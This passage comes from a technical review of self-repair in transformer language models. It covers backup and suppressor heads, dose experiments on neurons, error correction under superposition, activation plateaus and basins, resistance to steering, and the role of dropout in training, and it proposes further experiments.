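| Llama neuron 23.8972 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma neuron 38.7088 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
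| Qwen neuron 27.13033 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral neuron 31.8773 | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |
| Mistral neuron 24.4907 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.19 |

The first four neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues feature, all oppose the right verdict in the intact model. They still oppose it at a dose of 0, when the core no longer favours either verdict, so they must also be opposing evidence for the right verdict from elsewhere in the network. They therefore suppress the right verdict rather than act as backups. Of the 52 counterweights, 33 have fits that are negative at a dose of 0.

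Mistral neuron 24.4907 closely matches proportional correction. On average, it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the right verdict more and more as the core's signal weakens. The other counterweights that support the right verdict at a dose of 0 are mostly very weak. Neuron 24.4907 is only a candidate, since its average could hide different behaviour on true and false statements.

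A head that suppresses earlier layers' predictions might also be correcting errors, if its function is to make those predictions more moderate. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. They caution that this may be a side effect rather than the reason the head formed.

Suppression can also correct a wrong answer while a model is still learning. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters on the Mary-and-John task. Early in training, the models rated the wrong name, "John", as more likely because some heads copied the name that appears twice. In the 160M model, the head that later suppresses "John" hardly attended to the second "John" at this stage, but it became active as performance recovered. Replacing only this head in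 the early models with its fully trained version produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in the margin reached by the end of training.

Training might therefore favour suppression because it prevents errors. The compensation that appears after an ablation would then be a by-product of a mechanism that corrects a different kind of error. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports opposition between adjacent layers, so suppression of some kind may be widespread.

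The dose experiment also covers only one true-or-false task, apart from the small test in GPT-2. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off instead of following the line. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their law does not describe components that have almost no coupling in the intact network and become active only after an ablation, and that their results do not rule them out.

### Inject a wrong or excessive signal

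A more direct test is to add a signal that is wrong or too strong and see what the later components do. If they correct errors, they should move the output toward the right answer, whereas if they only suppress, they should oppose whatever signal the earlier components wrote.

Reversing the signal on a single prompt isn't enough, because when the signal favours the wrong name, pushing against it is the same as pushing toward the right name. Researchers also need to insert the same signal into prompts with different right answers. They could take the name movers' output from a prompt where "Mary" is right and insert it into other prompts, some where "Mary" is right and some where "John" is. The table shows how a suppressor and a proportional corrector would respond if both had a gain of −0.7. Positive numbers are a push toward "Mary", and negative numbers are a push toward "John".

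| Signal written | Right answer | Suppressor | Corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary", normal strength | "Mary" | −0.7 | 0 |
| "Mary", normal strength | "John" | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| "Mary", double strength | "Mary" | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| "Mary", double strength | "John" | −1.4 | −2.1 |

The suppressor's response depends only on the signal, while the corrector's also depends on which answer is right. Doubling the signal lowers both responses by 0.7, so an excessive signal alone doesn't distinguish them.

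Another useful check would be to inject a third name, such as "Alice". A suppressor would lower the logit of "Alice" and leave the others mostly unchanged, while a corrector should also restore "Mary" if the injected signal has displaced it. Recording each name's logit separately would show this difference, which a margin between two names could hide.

The injection must leave the later components enough information to find the right answer, or even a true corrector will fail the test. Researchers should also freeze normalization and keep the signal close to its natural range. Ahmad and colleagues used doses from +1 to −7, which include signals for the wrong verdict at normal and excessive strength, but no excessive signal for the right verdict.

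Their results at a dose of −1 partly answer this question. At that dose, the core signals the wrong verdict, but the models still give the right one on average. The Gemma neuron pushes toward the right verdict and supplies 31% of the remaining margin on true statements. The Qwen neuron still pushes toward the wrong verdict, and changes direction only at stronger doses, when the model's verdict has become wrong. So Gemma's neuron seems to oppose mainly the core, while Qwen's seems to oppose the model's overall verdict. Neither supports the right verdict in the intact model, so both look more like suppressors than correctors that restore a normal signal.

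Rushing and Nanda fed heads their own output, which tests how the heads respond to an excessive signal. Some heads then contributed less, but the experiment didn't vary whether the signal was right or wrong, so it cannot show whether the heads were correcting an error.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a wrong-signal test on whole responses. The experimenters added irrelevant signals to the residual stream of five models while the models answered questions. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes wrote a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. None of the other four recovered at a substantial rate. A control experiment showed that when the model corrected itself depended largely on the text it had already written. The model can take its own off-topic words as input and respond to them, which a later layer cannot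 do within a single pass. But the text did not fully explain why the model then stayed on topic, so the network may also correct some of the error internally.

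## Look for correction in networks with no part removed

Networks are usually trained with every component in place, so any error correction they learn must be a response to errors that arise in the intact network. Researchers test for this correction by slightly disturbing an intact network's internal state, or by comparing what successive layers write to that state. Evidence of correction would give self-repair a plausible origin, but researchers would still have to show that the same mechanism responds when a component is missing.

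### Interference as a source of everyday errors

The main candidate for such errors is interference between features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the language of a text. Researchers commonly assume that each feature has its own direction in the residual stream. A stream with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than the stream has dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, describe the evidence for superposition in language models as indirect. It comes mainly from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a model's internal state into a large set of directions, many of them interpretable.

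Superposition makes features interfere with one another. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a reading of one feature picks up about 1.6% of every other active feature. If 40 features are active at strength 1, these errors partly cancel and come to about √40 × 0.016 = 0.1. A layer that computes with these readings passes the errors on and adds its own. If 25 layers each added an independent error of 0.1, the total would be about 0.5, and active features would be hard to distinguish from inactive ones in later layers.

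Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, included an error-correction circuit in their theoretical networks. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that accumulating errors had limited an earlier construction to a single layer, and that removing the errors allows any number of layers. These are mathematical constructions, so they show why a network might need to correct errors, but not that trained networks correct them.

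To see what cleaning can achieve, suppose a feature is either off (0) or on (1), and a layer replaces each noisy reading x with ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5):

| Reading | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cleaning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The layer removes errors of 0.1 in either direction. It also repairs a small loss, raising 0.8 back to 1. But if an ablation lowers an active feature from 1 to 0.3, the layer lowers it further. If the ablation removes the feature altogether, its value is 0, the same as for a feature that was never on, and the layer leaves it there.

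### Stable regions appear during training

In this line of research, an activation is the residual stream vector at one position. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, found plateaus in GPT-2, regions where small changes to an activation hardly affected the output, and suggested error correction as a possible explanation. They also reported that moving an activation toward another real activation affected the output more than moving it in a random direction, but later became less confident in this result because of problems with the baseline.

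Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied plateaus in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, replaced A with A + t(B − A), and raised t from 0 to 1. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For two prompts that differed only in that one had "mist" where the other had "dust", the output changed almost evenly. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the first two prompts lie in separate stable regions and the second two lie in the same one.

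They then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages to follow the regions through training. In randomly initialized OLMo models, the output changed almost linearly with t. The jump became sharper with training and was sharper in larger models. So the architecture alone does not produce stable regions, but we can't tell what the regions are for from the fact that they emerge in training.

A plateau by itself is weak evidence of correction, because saturation also produces a flat response and an activation in a stable region is equally stable whether the prediction is right or wrong. But plateaus seem to be specific to activations that real text produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found no comparable plateaus around artificial activations built from SAE directions. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim,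 2025) found that plateaus become more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement, which suggests that many layers contribute.

### Do networks let features through and suppress mixtures?

A network that cleans up interference should not resist every disturbance equally. A push along a single feature could be a real signal, so the network should respond to it. A push of the same size spread over many features is more likely to be noise, so the network should suppress it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction, and tested for it in three steps:

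1. They rotated an activation at layer 2 toward a chosen direction, keeping its length constant.
2. They increased the angle until the activation at the second-to-last layer had moved by a set distance, and recorded how large a push this took.
3. They repeated this for another direction and for mixtures of the two.

Let x and y be the parts of a mixed push along the two directions, each divided by the push that its direction needs alone. The plateau then ends where

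xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

The exponent p describes how differently the network treats mixtures. If p is 2, an even mixture needs the same total push as a single direction, so neither direction is special. If p is above 2, the mixture needs a larger push. For an even mixture of n equally sensitive directions, the formula gives a factor of n^(1/2 − 1/p):

| p | Push needed for a mixture of 2 | Push needed for a mixture of 100 |
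|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 2.15 |
| 3.4 | 1.15 | 2.58 |

The experiment covered only pairs, so the last column assumes that the formula also holds for larger mixtures.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared six kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B:

| Direction | How they obtained it | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.30 |
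| SAE | Most active directions of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | Search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Random | Drawn at random | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Principal component | Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.97 |

The random differences are the strictest control, because they differ from the concept directions only in that the paired texts share no concept. The result for concepts also held in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. Across all models and settings, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. Gradually rotating concept directions toward random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2. This makes sense if a random direction is already a mixture of many features, because mixing it with another would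 then change little.

An exponent of exactly 2 would be a problem for the superposition account, because the response would then depend on a weighted sum of squares. Such a sum can single out at most as many independent directions as the stream has dimensions, so the response could not favour a larger set of features.

The measured values may be too low because the concept directions only approximate the features the model uses. In a small denoising network whose true features are known, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. However, this network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so it supports the method more than the exact numbers.

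The finding that models respond differently to feature directions seems robust, but its link to error correction is less certain. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect some other learned robustness. In preliminary work, they found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features.

Even if the mechanism does correct errors, it explains self-repair poorly, because it resists changes along feature directions less than changes along mixtures of them. If a name mover writes "Mary" along a feature direction, ablating the name mover causes a change along that direction, which feature-specific correction lets through.

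### Basins attract activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied how layers reshape the space around an activation. They drew circles through real activations, keeping vector length constant, and passed every point on each circle through several layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They call a region a basin if the layers move neighbouring points in it closer together relative to the surrounding space.

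Circles through two real activations usually showed two basins separated by a barrier, where the layers pulled points apart. Finlayson and colleagues then drew artificial activations from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Pairs of these generally shared a basin. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC between 0.938 and 0.996.

The artificial activations also seemed to drift toward more natural states. Real activations usually grow moderately in length from layer to layer, but artificial ones shrank at many layers. For a vector to shrink, a layer must add an output that points partly against it, which is unlikely by chance in so many dimensions. After more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this as evidence that the model moves them into natural regions.

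This result is suggestive, but an artificial activation could grow at the same rate as a real one without resembling it in other ways. Artificial activations also don't come from an original prompt, so the network has no lost fact to restore. The experiment can therefore show that the network moves activations toward plausible states, but not that it recovers the correct one.

Their steering experiments, which add a vector to activations to change a model's behaviour, show why the difference matters. Llama 3 8B Instruct has one basin for complying with a request and another for refusing it. When the researchers moved only the activation at the first token of the response into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer "Why is the sky blue?" The activations at later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin too, so the model did not correct the error. If an ablation carries an activation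 across a boundary in the same way, the basin on the other side could stabilize the wrong answer.

They also set the steering strength separately for each activation, so that the steered activation landed at the bottom of a neighbouring basin. When steering from English to Chinese on general web text, 6.6% of predictions were not Chinese, compared with 8.2% at the best fixed strength. So the basins help predict what a model will do, as well as describe its geometry.

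Finlayson and colleagues call this error correction "passive dynamics" and compare it to a dead trout, whose body can swim upstream in turbulent water without muscular control. But evolution shaped the trout's body, and training could likewise have shaped a model's weights to move activations toward good states without any component detecting an error. Error correction could therefore be both passive and learned, and so could the "passive release" that Ahmad and colleagues infer from their dose law.

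### Injected vectors fade

Researchers can also look for correction by adding a vector to the residual stream and following it through the network. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this in Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for concepts such as "betrayal". Over later layers, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and normal streams returned toward 1, and the disturbance's component along the injected vector decayed roughly exponentially.

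The cosine result alone could arise without any correction. Suppose the normal vector has length 10 and the injection adds 5 at right angles to it, which gives a cosine of 0.89. If later layers add another 30 along the normal vector in both runs, the cosine rises to 0.99, even though the injected 5 has not shrunk.

The decay along the injected vector is better evidence, because the disturbance can only shrink along that direction if later layers write against it. Still, those layers may not restore the normal state. The same model could identify, with up to 88% accuracy, which of ten sentences had received an injection, so an injection can leave traces elsewhere even if it fades along its own direction. The decay would also occur if later layers opposed any strong signal, right or wrong. Hahami and colleagues studied only one model, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

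### Adjacent layers oppose each other

Later layers also partly cancel the output of earlier ones when no part of the network has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what each layer adds to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both outputs have the same length, the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

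The opposition between adjacent layers develops during training. In OLMo 7B, there was no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it was visible by 21% and then grew stronger. It was absent in GPT-2 and Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture such as dropout might explain its absence. GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads, so self-repair evidently doesn't require this opposition.

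Scaling a layer's output tests whether the next layer responds to it directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling the output strengthened the opposition and reducing it weakened the opposition, almost linearly. Removing the output altogether made the cosine positive, most strongly in the earlier layers, so the next layer wrote partly in the direction of the missing output.

This is the closest link between the behaviour of intact networks and ablation. A layer that only suppressed its predecessor would have nothing to oppose after the removal, so its output should have a cosine of about zero with the missing output. A corrector whose target lies between zero and the normal signal should produce a positive cosine. But a simpler explanation is that, with the previous layer's output gone, the next layer receives the same input as the previous layer did, and will produce a similar vector if the two layers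 do similar things. The cosine also doesn't measure how much of the missing output the next layer replaces. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the response could come from an unrelated mechanism.

The opposition is selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the next layer responds to small changes along the fifty strongest directions in the previous layer's output. The next layer cancelled changes along many of these directions almost completely, but reinforced others by about half. They propose that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In the number "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the last token, and the next layer might remove the wrong ones.

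If so, this would be error correction during ordinary use, but they did not test that. They would have to show that the cancelled features are wrong more often than the reinforced ones. The token statistics are compatible with error correction. Opposition was most frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, and almost absent on the token that marks the beginning of a text.

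The opposition could be a side effect of normalization. Each layer reads a normalized version of the stream, which lacks the information about the vector's length that the layer would need to scale its output. Layers might therefore write too much, and the next layer would remove the excess. But the opposition also occurs in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize differently, and an excess in overall size would not explain why the next layer reinforces some directions.

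### Recovery over several tokens

Networks can also recover from errors in their input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on error-free arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers. The 10-layer model still predicted the next number correctly half the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupted. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, it could tolerate 90% corruption.

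To find where the recovery happens, Garg and Beck inserted activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, one position at a time. In the first layer, this had about 20 times more effect at corrupted positions than at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, clean positions mattered more, and in late layers almost all of the effect came from the position that makes the prediction. They found a similar shift in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

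However, surplus information could explain much of this. A long sequence contains many pairs of numbers that reveal the same step size, so the model can lose several and still find the rule. When the prediction was right, the activation at the final position stayed close to its value on the clean sequence in every layer, with a cosine of about 0.95, so the model seems to have avoided the error rather than recovered from it. When the prediction was wrong, the cosine fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. Corrupted positions may lose their influence because later layers stop using information from them, rather than because the network repairs them. Garg and Beck describe input restoration as related to, but distinct from, self-repair after ablation.

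Recovery from steering is a clearer case of correction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models off topic at every token. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses, compared with less than 1% for each of the four smaller models. No model restarted in nearly 8,000 trials without steering.

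McKenzie and colleagues also gave the same model, without steering, the off-topic beginnings of these responses. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. Under steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

The researchers scored continuations under steering to see why the model stayed on topic after a restart. The average score was 8.7 without on-topic text before the continuation, 30.4 after on-topic text from an unsteered run, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a restart. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism, or the model's own correction may be more useful context than other on-topic text. When the researchers set 26 SAE directions associated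 with restarts to zero, the rate of successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random directions did not lower it.

This is feedback in the full sense, because the model can respond to an error repeatedly while the disturbance continues. Similar feedback may help a model judge a finished answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a token after the answer carried enough information to restore the model's ability to detect its errors. Ablating this token had no detectable effect, so the information must also have another route. A single pass has no such feedback loop, so recovery over several tokens is weak evidence about self-repair within a single pass.

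### Connect natural correction to self-repair

Moving a network toward a plausible state does not by itself restore a particular fact. In the Mary-and-John task, both names are plausible, and it is unclear whether the components that correct everyday errors can restore the right name.

An experiment could test the link directly in GPT-2 small, where researchers already know the name movers and many of their backups:

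1. Find sentences in which the name movers of the intact network contribute unusually little to the right name. These are natural errors.
2. Replace the name movers' output with their output on a similar sentence that has the same right answer and a normal contribution. Record which later components then push less for the right name. These components were responding to the natural error.
3. Take new sentences on which the name movers work normally, ablate the name movers, and measure the self-repair.
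4. Repeat the ablation while freezing the components found in step 2, and compare the result with freezing other components that contribute equally in the intact network.

If the components that respond to natural errors also produce the repair, freezing them should remove much more of the repair than freezing the others. The second step is needed because a correlation alone would be misleading. An unusual sentence might weaken the name movers and strengthen the backups for separate reasons, in which case replacing the name movers' output would not change what the backups do.

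Inserting a wrong name, as in the test for suppressors, would also help here, because a pull toward plausible states and the restoration of a lost fact lead to different results. Suppose "Mary" is the right answer:

| Change to the name movers' output | Pull toward plausible states | Restoration of the lost fact |
|---|---|---|
| Small random disturbance | The disturbance shrinks | No specific prediction |
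| Removed | The stream moves toward a natural state, which may favour either name | Later components push for "Mary" |
| Replaced by a normal signal for "John" | The stream stays in a state that favours "John" | Later components push for "Mary" |

Researchers should again freeze normalization and record each name's logit separately. Natural errors are probably much smaller than the error caused by removing three heads, so it would also help to weaken the name movers in steps and compare the responses to natural and artificial errors of the same size.

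## Ask whether training favoured the compensation because it corrects errors

Even a clear link between natural errors and self-repair would not show that training favoured the compensation because it corrects errors. A network could correct errors with components that training built for another purpose. To find out, researchers would have to track how the compensation developed during training, or train new networks under different conditions.

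### Arising in training is not enough

Compensation by name movers and their backups must arise in training, since a randomly initialized network has neither. Ahmad and colleagues found the same response to a weakened signal in the base versions of their four models, so it doesn't depend on instruction tuning. But the compensation could still be a by-product of training. Evolution produced both the heart's pumping and its thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

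Gradient descent, the procedure that trains these networks, changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. In the constructed network of Gong and colleagues, the push toward the answer is 1 while the primary heads work, and equals the backup's activity b when they are gone. If the primary heads fail in a fraction p of training examples, then

average loss = (1 − p) × L(1) + p × L(b)

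where L(m) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is the loss for a two-way choice with margin m. Only the last term depends on b, so the pressure to strengthen the backup is

pressure on b = p / (1 + eᵇ)

For an inactive backup (b = 0), the pressure is 0.05 if the primary heads fail 10% of the time, 0.0005 if they fail 0.1% of the time, and zero if they never fail. Training therefore cannot favour an inactive backup unless the primary heads sometimes fail.

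The known backups in GPT-2 small are slightly active all the time, so training may have favoured them for what they do when nothing is missing. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts, but they think parts can easily look redundant on a narrow slice of the training text. Two heads that both copy "Mary" in this task may do different things on other sentences. If so, the backup behaviour is a by-product of learning from varied text.

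### What dropout can explain

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that GPT-2 small has backup heads because dropout during training made the model robust to "dysfunctional parts". McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout of single values or of whole layers, and wrote that this disproves the hypothesis.

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, which disproves the claim that compensation requires dropout. But they had no version of the model with dropout for comparison, so dropout could still strengthen the effect and could still be the main reason for the backups in GPT-2 small.

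Ordinary dropout switches off individual values, so it rarely removes a whole head. But if it also applies to attention weights, a head that attends almost entirely to one token can lose nearly all its signal. At a rate of 10%, at least one of three name movers would lose its weight on "Mary" 27% of the time, but all three would lose it only 0.1% of the time. So dropout would mainly prepare a network for losing one name mover, but the best-known experiments remove all three.

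A forum commenter who informally tested GPT-Neo had the impression that compensation is weaker without dropout. On repeated random tokens, three induction heads in one layer normally made the predictions worse, but made them better after a fourth head in the same layer was ablated. Since all four heads share a layer, later components must have used the three heads' output differently. GPT-Neo differs from GPT-2 in more than dropout, so the impression about dropout still needs testing.

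### Models trained with and without random removal

Several studies compare similar models with and without random removal in training. They measured how much damage a removal does, but not self-repair.

In *Scheduled DropHead*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020) trained English-to-German translation models while dropping random attention heads at a rate of 0.2. They then found the head in each layer whose removal did the most damage. The table shows the average loss in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones.

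| Type of head removed | Ordinary training | Constant head dropping | Head dropping with a varying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads within the English sentence | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Reads from the translation to the English sentence | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Reads within the translation | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

With a varying rate of head dropping, the damage was 22% to 40% smaller. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the work being spread over more heads, so that losing any one does less damage, which is additive voting and not repair. Their training also scaled up the remaining heads whenever it dropped one, which automatically compensated for part of the loss. The models with head dropping also had less dropout in their feed-forward (MLP) layers, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

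Dropping whole layers has larger effects. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, found that language models could lose many layers and still perform well only if layers had been randomly dropped during training. *ADMN* (2025) tests layer dropping separately in two stages of training for image classifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dropping rate of 0.2 when used.

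| Layers removed afterwards | No dropping | Dropping in pretraining only | Dropping in fine-tuning only | Dropping in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| 3 | 73.0 | 73.9 | 77.6 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 75.4 | 74.7 |
| 7 | 13.7 | 23.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |

Dropping layers during fine-tuning produced nearly all of the benefit. Pretraining with dropping helped little if fine-tuning did not continue it.

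*Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with more than 2,400 training runs and language models of up to 8.2 billion parameters. The average dropping rate during training predicted how well a model performed with layers missing. A 906-million-parameter model that skipped 10% of its layer computations over the whole of training, with the rate falling to zero by the end, had a loss only 0.10% higher than a model trained without dropping. The waste of parameters that McGrath and colleagues saw in such robustness may therefore be small.

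Part of this robustness cannot be self-repair. Elhoushi and colleagues stopped the model at an early layer and read off its prediction, so no later layers could compensate. The early layers must have learned to produce a usable prediction sooner. Skipping a middle layer is a more relevant test, because later layers can respond. Models that had dropped every other layer in training performed best when middle layers were skipped, but did no better when stopped early. Robustness therefore depended on which kind of failure had occurred during training, as one would expect if training favoured it.

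Experiments on small networks suggest that a network can also cope with dropout by using an error-correcting code. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated how much information survives if dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers. Without redundancy, a network keeps about (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity, or 28% after 12 layers with 10% dropout. With an error-correcting code, it can keep about 1 − D, or 90%, at any depth.

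They report that a trained autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, avoided the steep loss. Higher dropout also made activity more redundant, and in later layers this activity had a pattern typical of error-correcting codes, although they did not identify the code. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to 50%, possibly because redundant copies take up space. But redundant copies can preserve information without any component responding to a loss.

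In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and Pythia models with different dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted text better. One of the two editing methods they tested also changed facts more successfully in BERT trained without dropout, which led them to suggest that dropout creates several independent copies of each fact. Independent copies would again be votes. Liu and colleagues released their pretrained models, so other researchers could measure self-repair in them.

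Networks can learn to repair damage if training includes it. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) studied grids of cells that grow an image by applying the same small network again and again. All thirty models reproduced their target well, but only some were trained on damaged images, and the paper attributes those models' recovery from damage to that training. Unlike a transformer in a single pass, these networks can correct an error over repeated steps.

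### Could training cause its own failures?

If McGrath and colleagues' "natural dropout" conjecture is right, p in the formula above is greater than zero even in models trained without dropout. They also mention another possible cause, superposition, which would not require any component to break.

To test the conjecture, researchers would first have to find the breaks. They could save a model every few steps during training and look for heads whose contribution suddenly drops and later recovers. They could then check whether later components begin to compensate more after these breaks. The public Pythia checkpoints would not show short breaks because most are 1,000 steps apart.

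A correlation between how often heads break and how well they are backed up would not show that training favoured the compensation because it corrects errors. Heads with good backups might break more often because breaking them does little harm, so training does less to keep them intact. A better test would be to continue training from the same checkpoint twice, once normally and once with occasional artificial damage to a few heads. If compensation grows faster with the damage, natural breaks could have the same effect, provided they are frequent and severe enough. If the conjecture is right, a third continuation with smaller updates should show less compensation because fewer heads would break, but smaller updates also change what else the model learns.

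### Suppressors appear after copying

Dahiya and Blondin traced when suppression develops in three Pythia models. They selected the head that, at the end of training, most helps to suppress "John", the wrong name, and measured its attention to the second "John" at earlier checkpoints. The "worst step" is the checkpoint at which the model most often preferred the wrong name.

| Model | Worst step, out of 143,000 | Attention at that step | Attention at the next measured checkpoint | Attention at the end |
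|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2,000 | 0.9% | 84.9% | 93.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 2,000 | 6.2% | 72.2% | 33.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1,000 | 1.4% | not reported | 52.7% |

The suppressor in the two smaller models thus became active within the first few percent of training, shortly after copying began to cause errors. The 1B model has too few measurements to show the timing. In two GPT-2 models from Stanford, replacing the future suppressor's output also made almost no difference at step 1,500, but lowered the margin by 1.93 and 1.51 at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin found a related change in OLMo-1B but did not trace a suppressor.

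This order fits the idea that training favours suppression once there are copying errors to correct. But Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data might also determine the order. They propose changing how copying develops and measuring the effect on suppression. If delaying copying also delays suppression, the copying errors probably cause suppression to develop.

The timing is weaker evidence about compensation after an ablation. The Pythia heads in this study suppress the wrong name, whereas compensation in GPT-2 small comes from heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppressing the right name less. Researchers would need to measure self-repair at the same checkpoints. If it appears as soon as the suppressing heads do, it is probably a by-product of suppression.

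### Train models that differ only in random removal

A direct test of whether failures in training strengthen self-repair would go as follows:

1. Train several pairs of models. Both models in a pair start from the same weights and read the same text in the same order, but one of them loses random heads during training. The remaining heads are not scaled up.
2. Ablate heads in the finished models with normalization frozen and attention saturation checked. Record the lost direct effect and the change in the logit.
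3. Divide the total self-repair by the total direct effect. Report separately how much comes from heads that push more for the answer and how much from suppressors that push less against it.

Measuring only the damage, as Zhou and colleagues did, cannot separate repair from spare votes. In this illustration, random removal halves the damage in both cases:

| Model | Lost direct effect | Fall in logit | Self-repair | Share repaired |
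|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without random removal | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| With random removal, work spread over more heads | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40% |
| With random removal, stronger repair | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% |

If training favours repair when components fail, the share should rise, mainly because other heads contribute more towards the answer. If compensation is only a by-product, the share should stay about the same, though it could still rise if random removal happens to strengthen copying and, with it, suppression. The separate figures help distinguish these two causes of a rise.

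A higher share in the model trained with dropout would show that failures can lead a network to learn repair, but not that this happened in models that never lost a component. An equal share would count against the idea that dropout strengthens repair, but it would not rule out natural dropout, because components could fail on their own in both models.

The comparison could also be misleading if random removal makes the model worse overall, because removing a head from a weaker model may do less damage and so leave less to repair. Researchers should therefore compare models at the same loss. A given head may also end up with a different function in each model, so comparing groups of heads with similar direct effects is safer than comparing head 9.6 in one model with head 9.6 in the other.

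A first version of the test could use the models that Liu and colleagues released, which would take less compute. However, the dropout in those models removes individual values, so a null result would be little evidence about the effect of losing whole heads.

### Block the response on ordinary text

The other experiment tests what the compensating response contributes to predictions when no component has been removed. Researchers choose a later head that does some of the repair and, in that head's input only, replace the earlier component's output with its average on similar text. All other components still receive the real output. The later head can no longer adjust to the earlier component, and researchers can see which predictions get worse.

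| Possible benefit of the response | What should get worse when it is blocked |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Predictions where the earlier component is unusually weak or wrong, even after recalibration |
| Calibration | Confidence, but recalibration should restore the loss |
| Avoiding repetition | Predictions where the model would otherwise repeat a recent word |
| None, because it is a by-product | Little, or no particular group of predictions |

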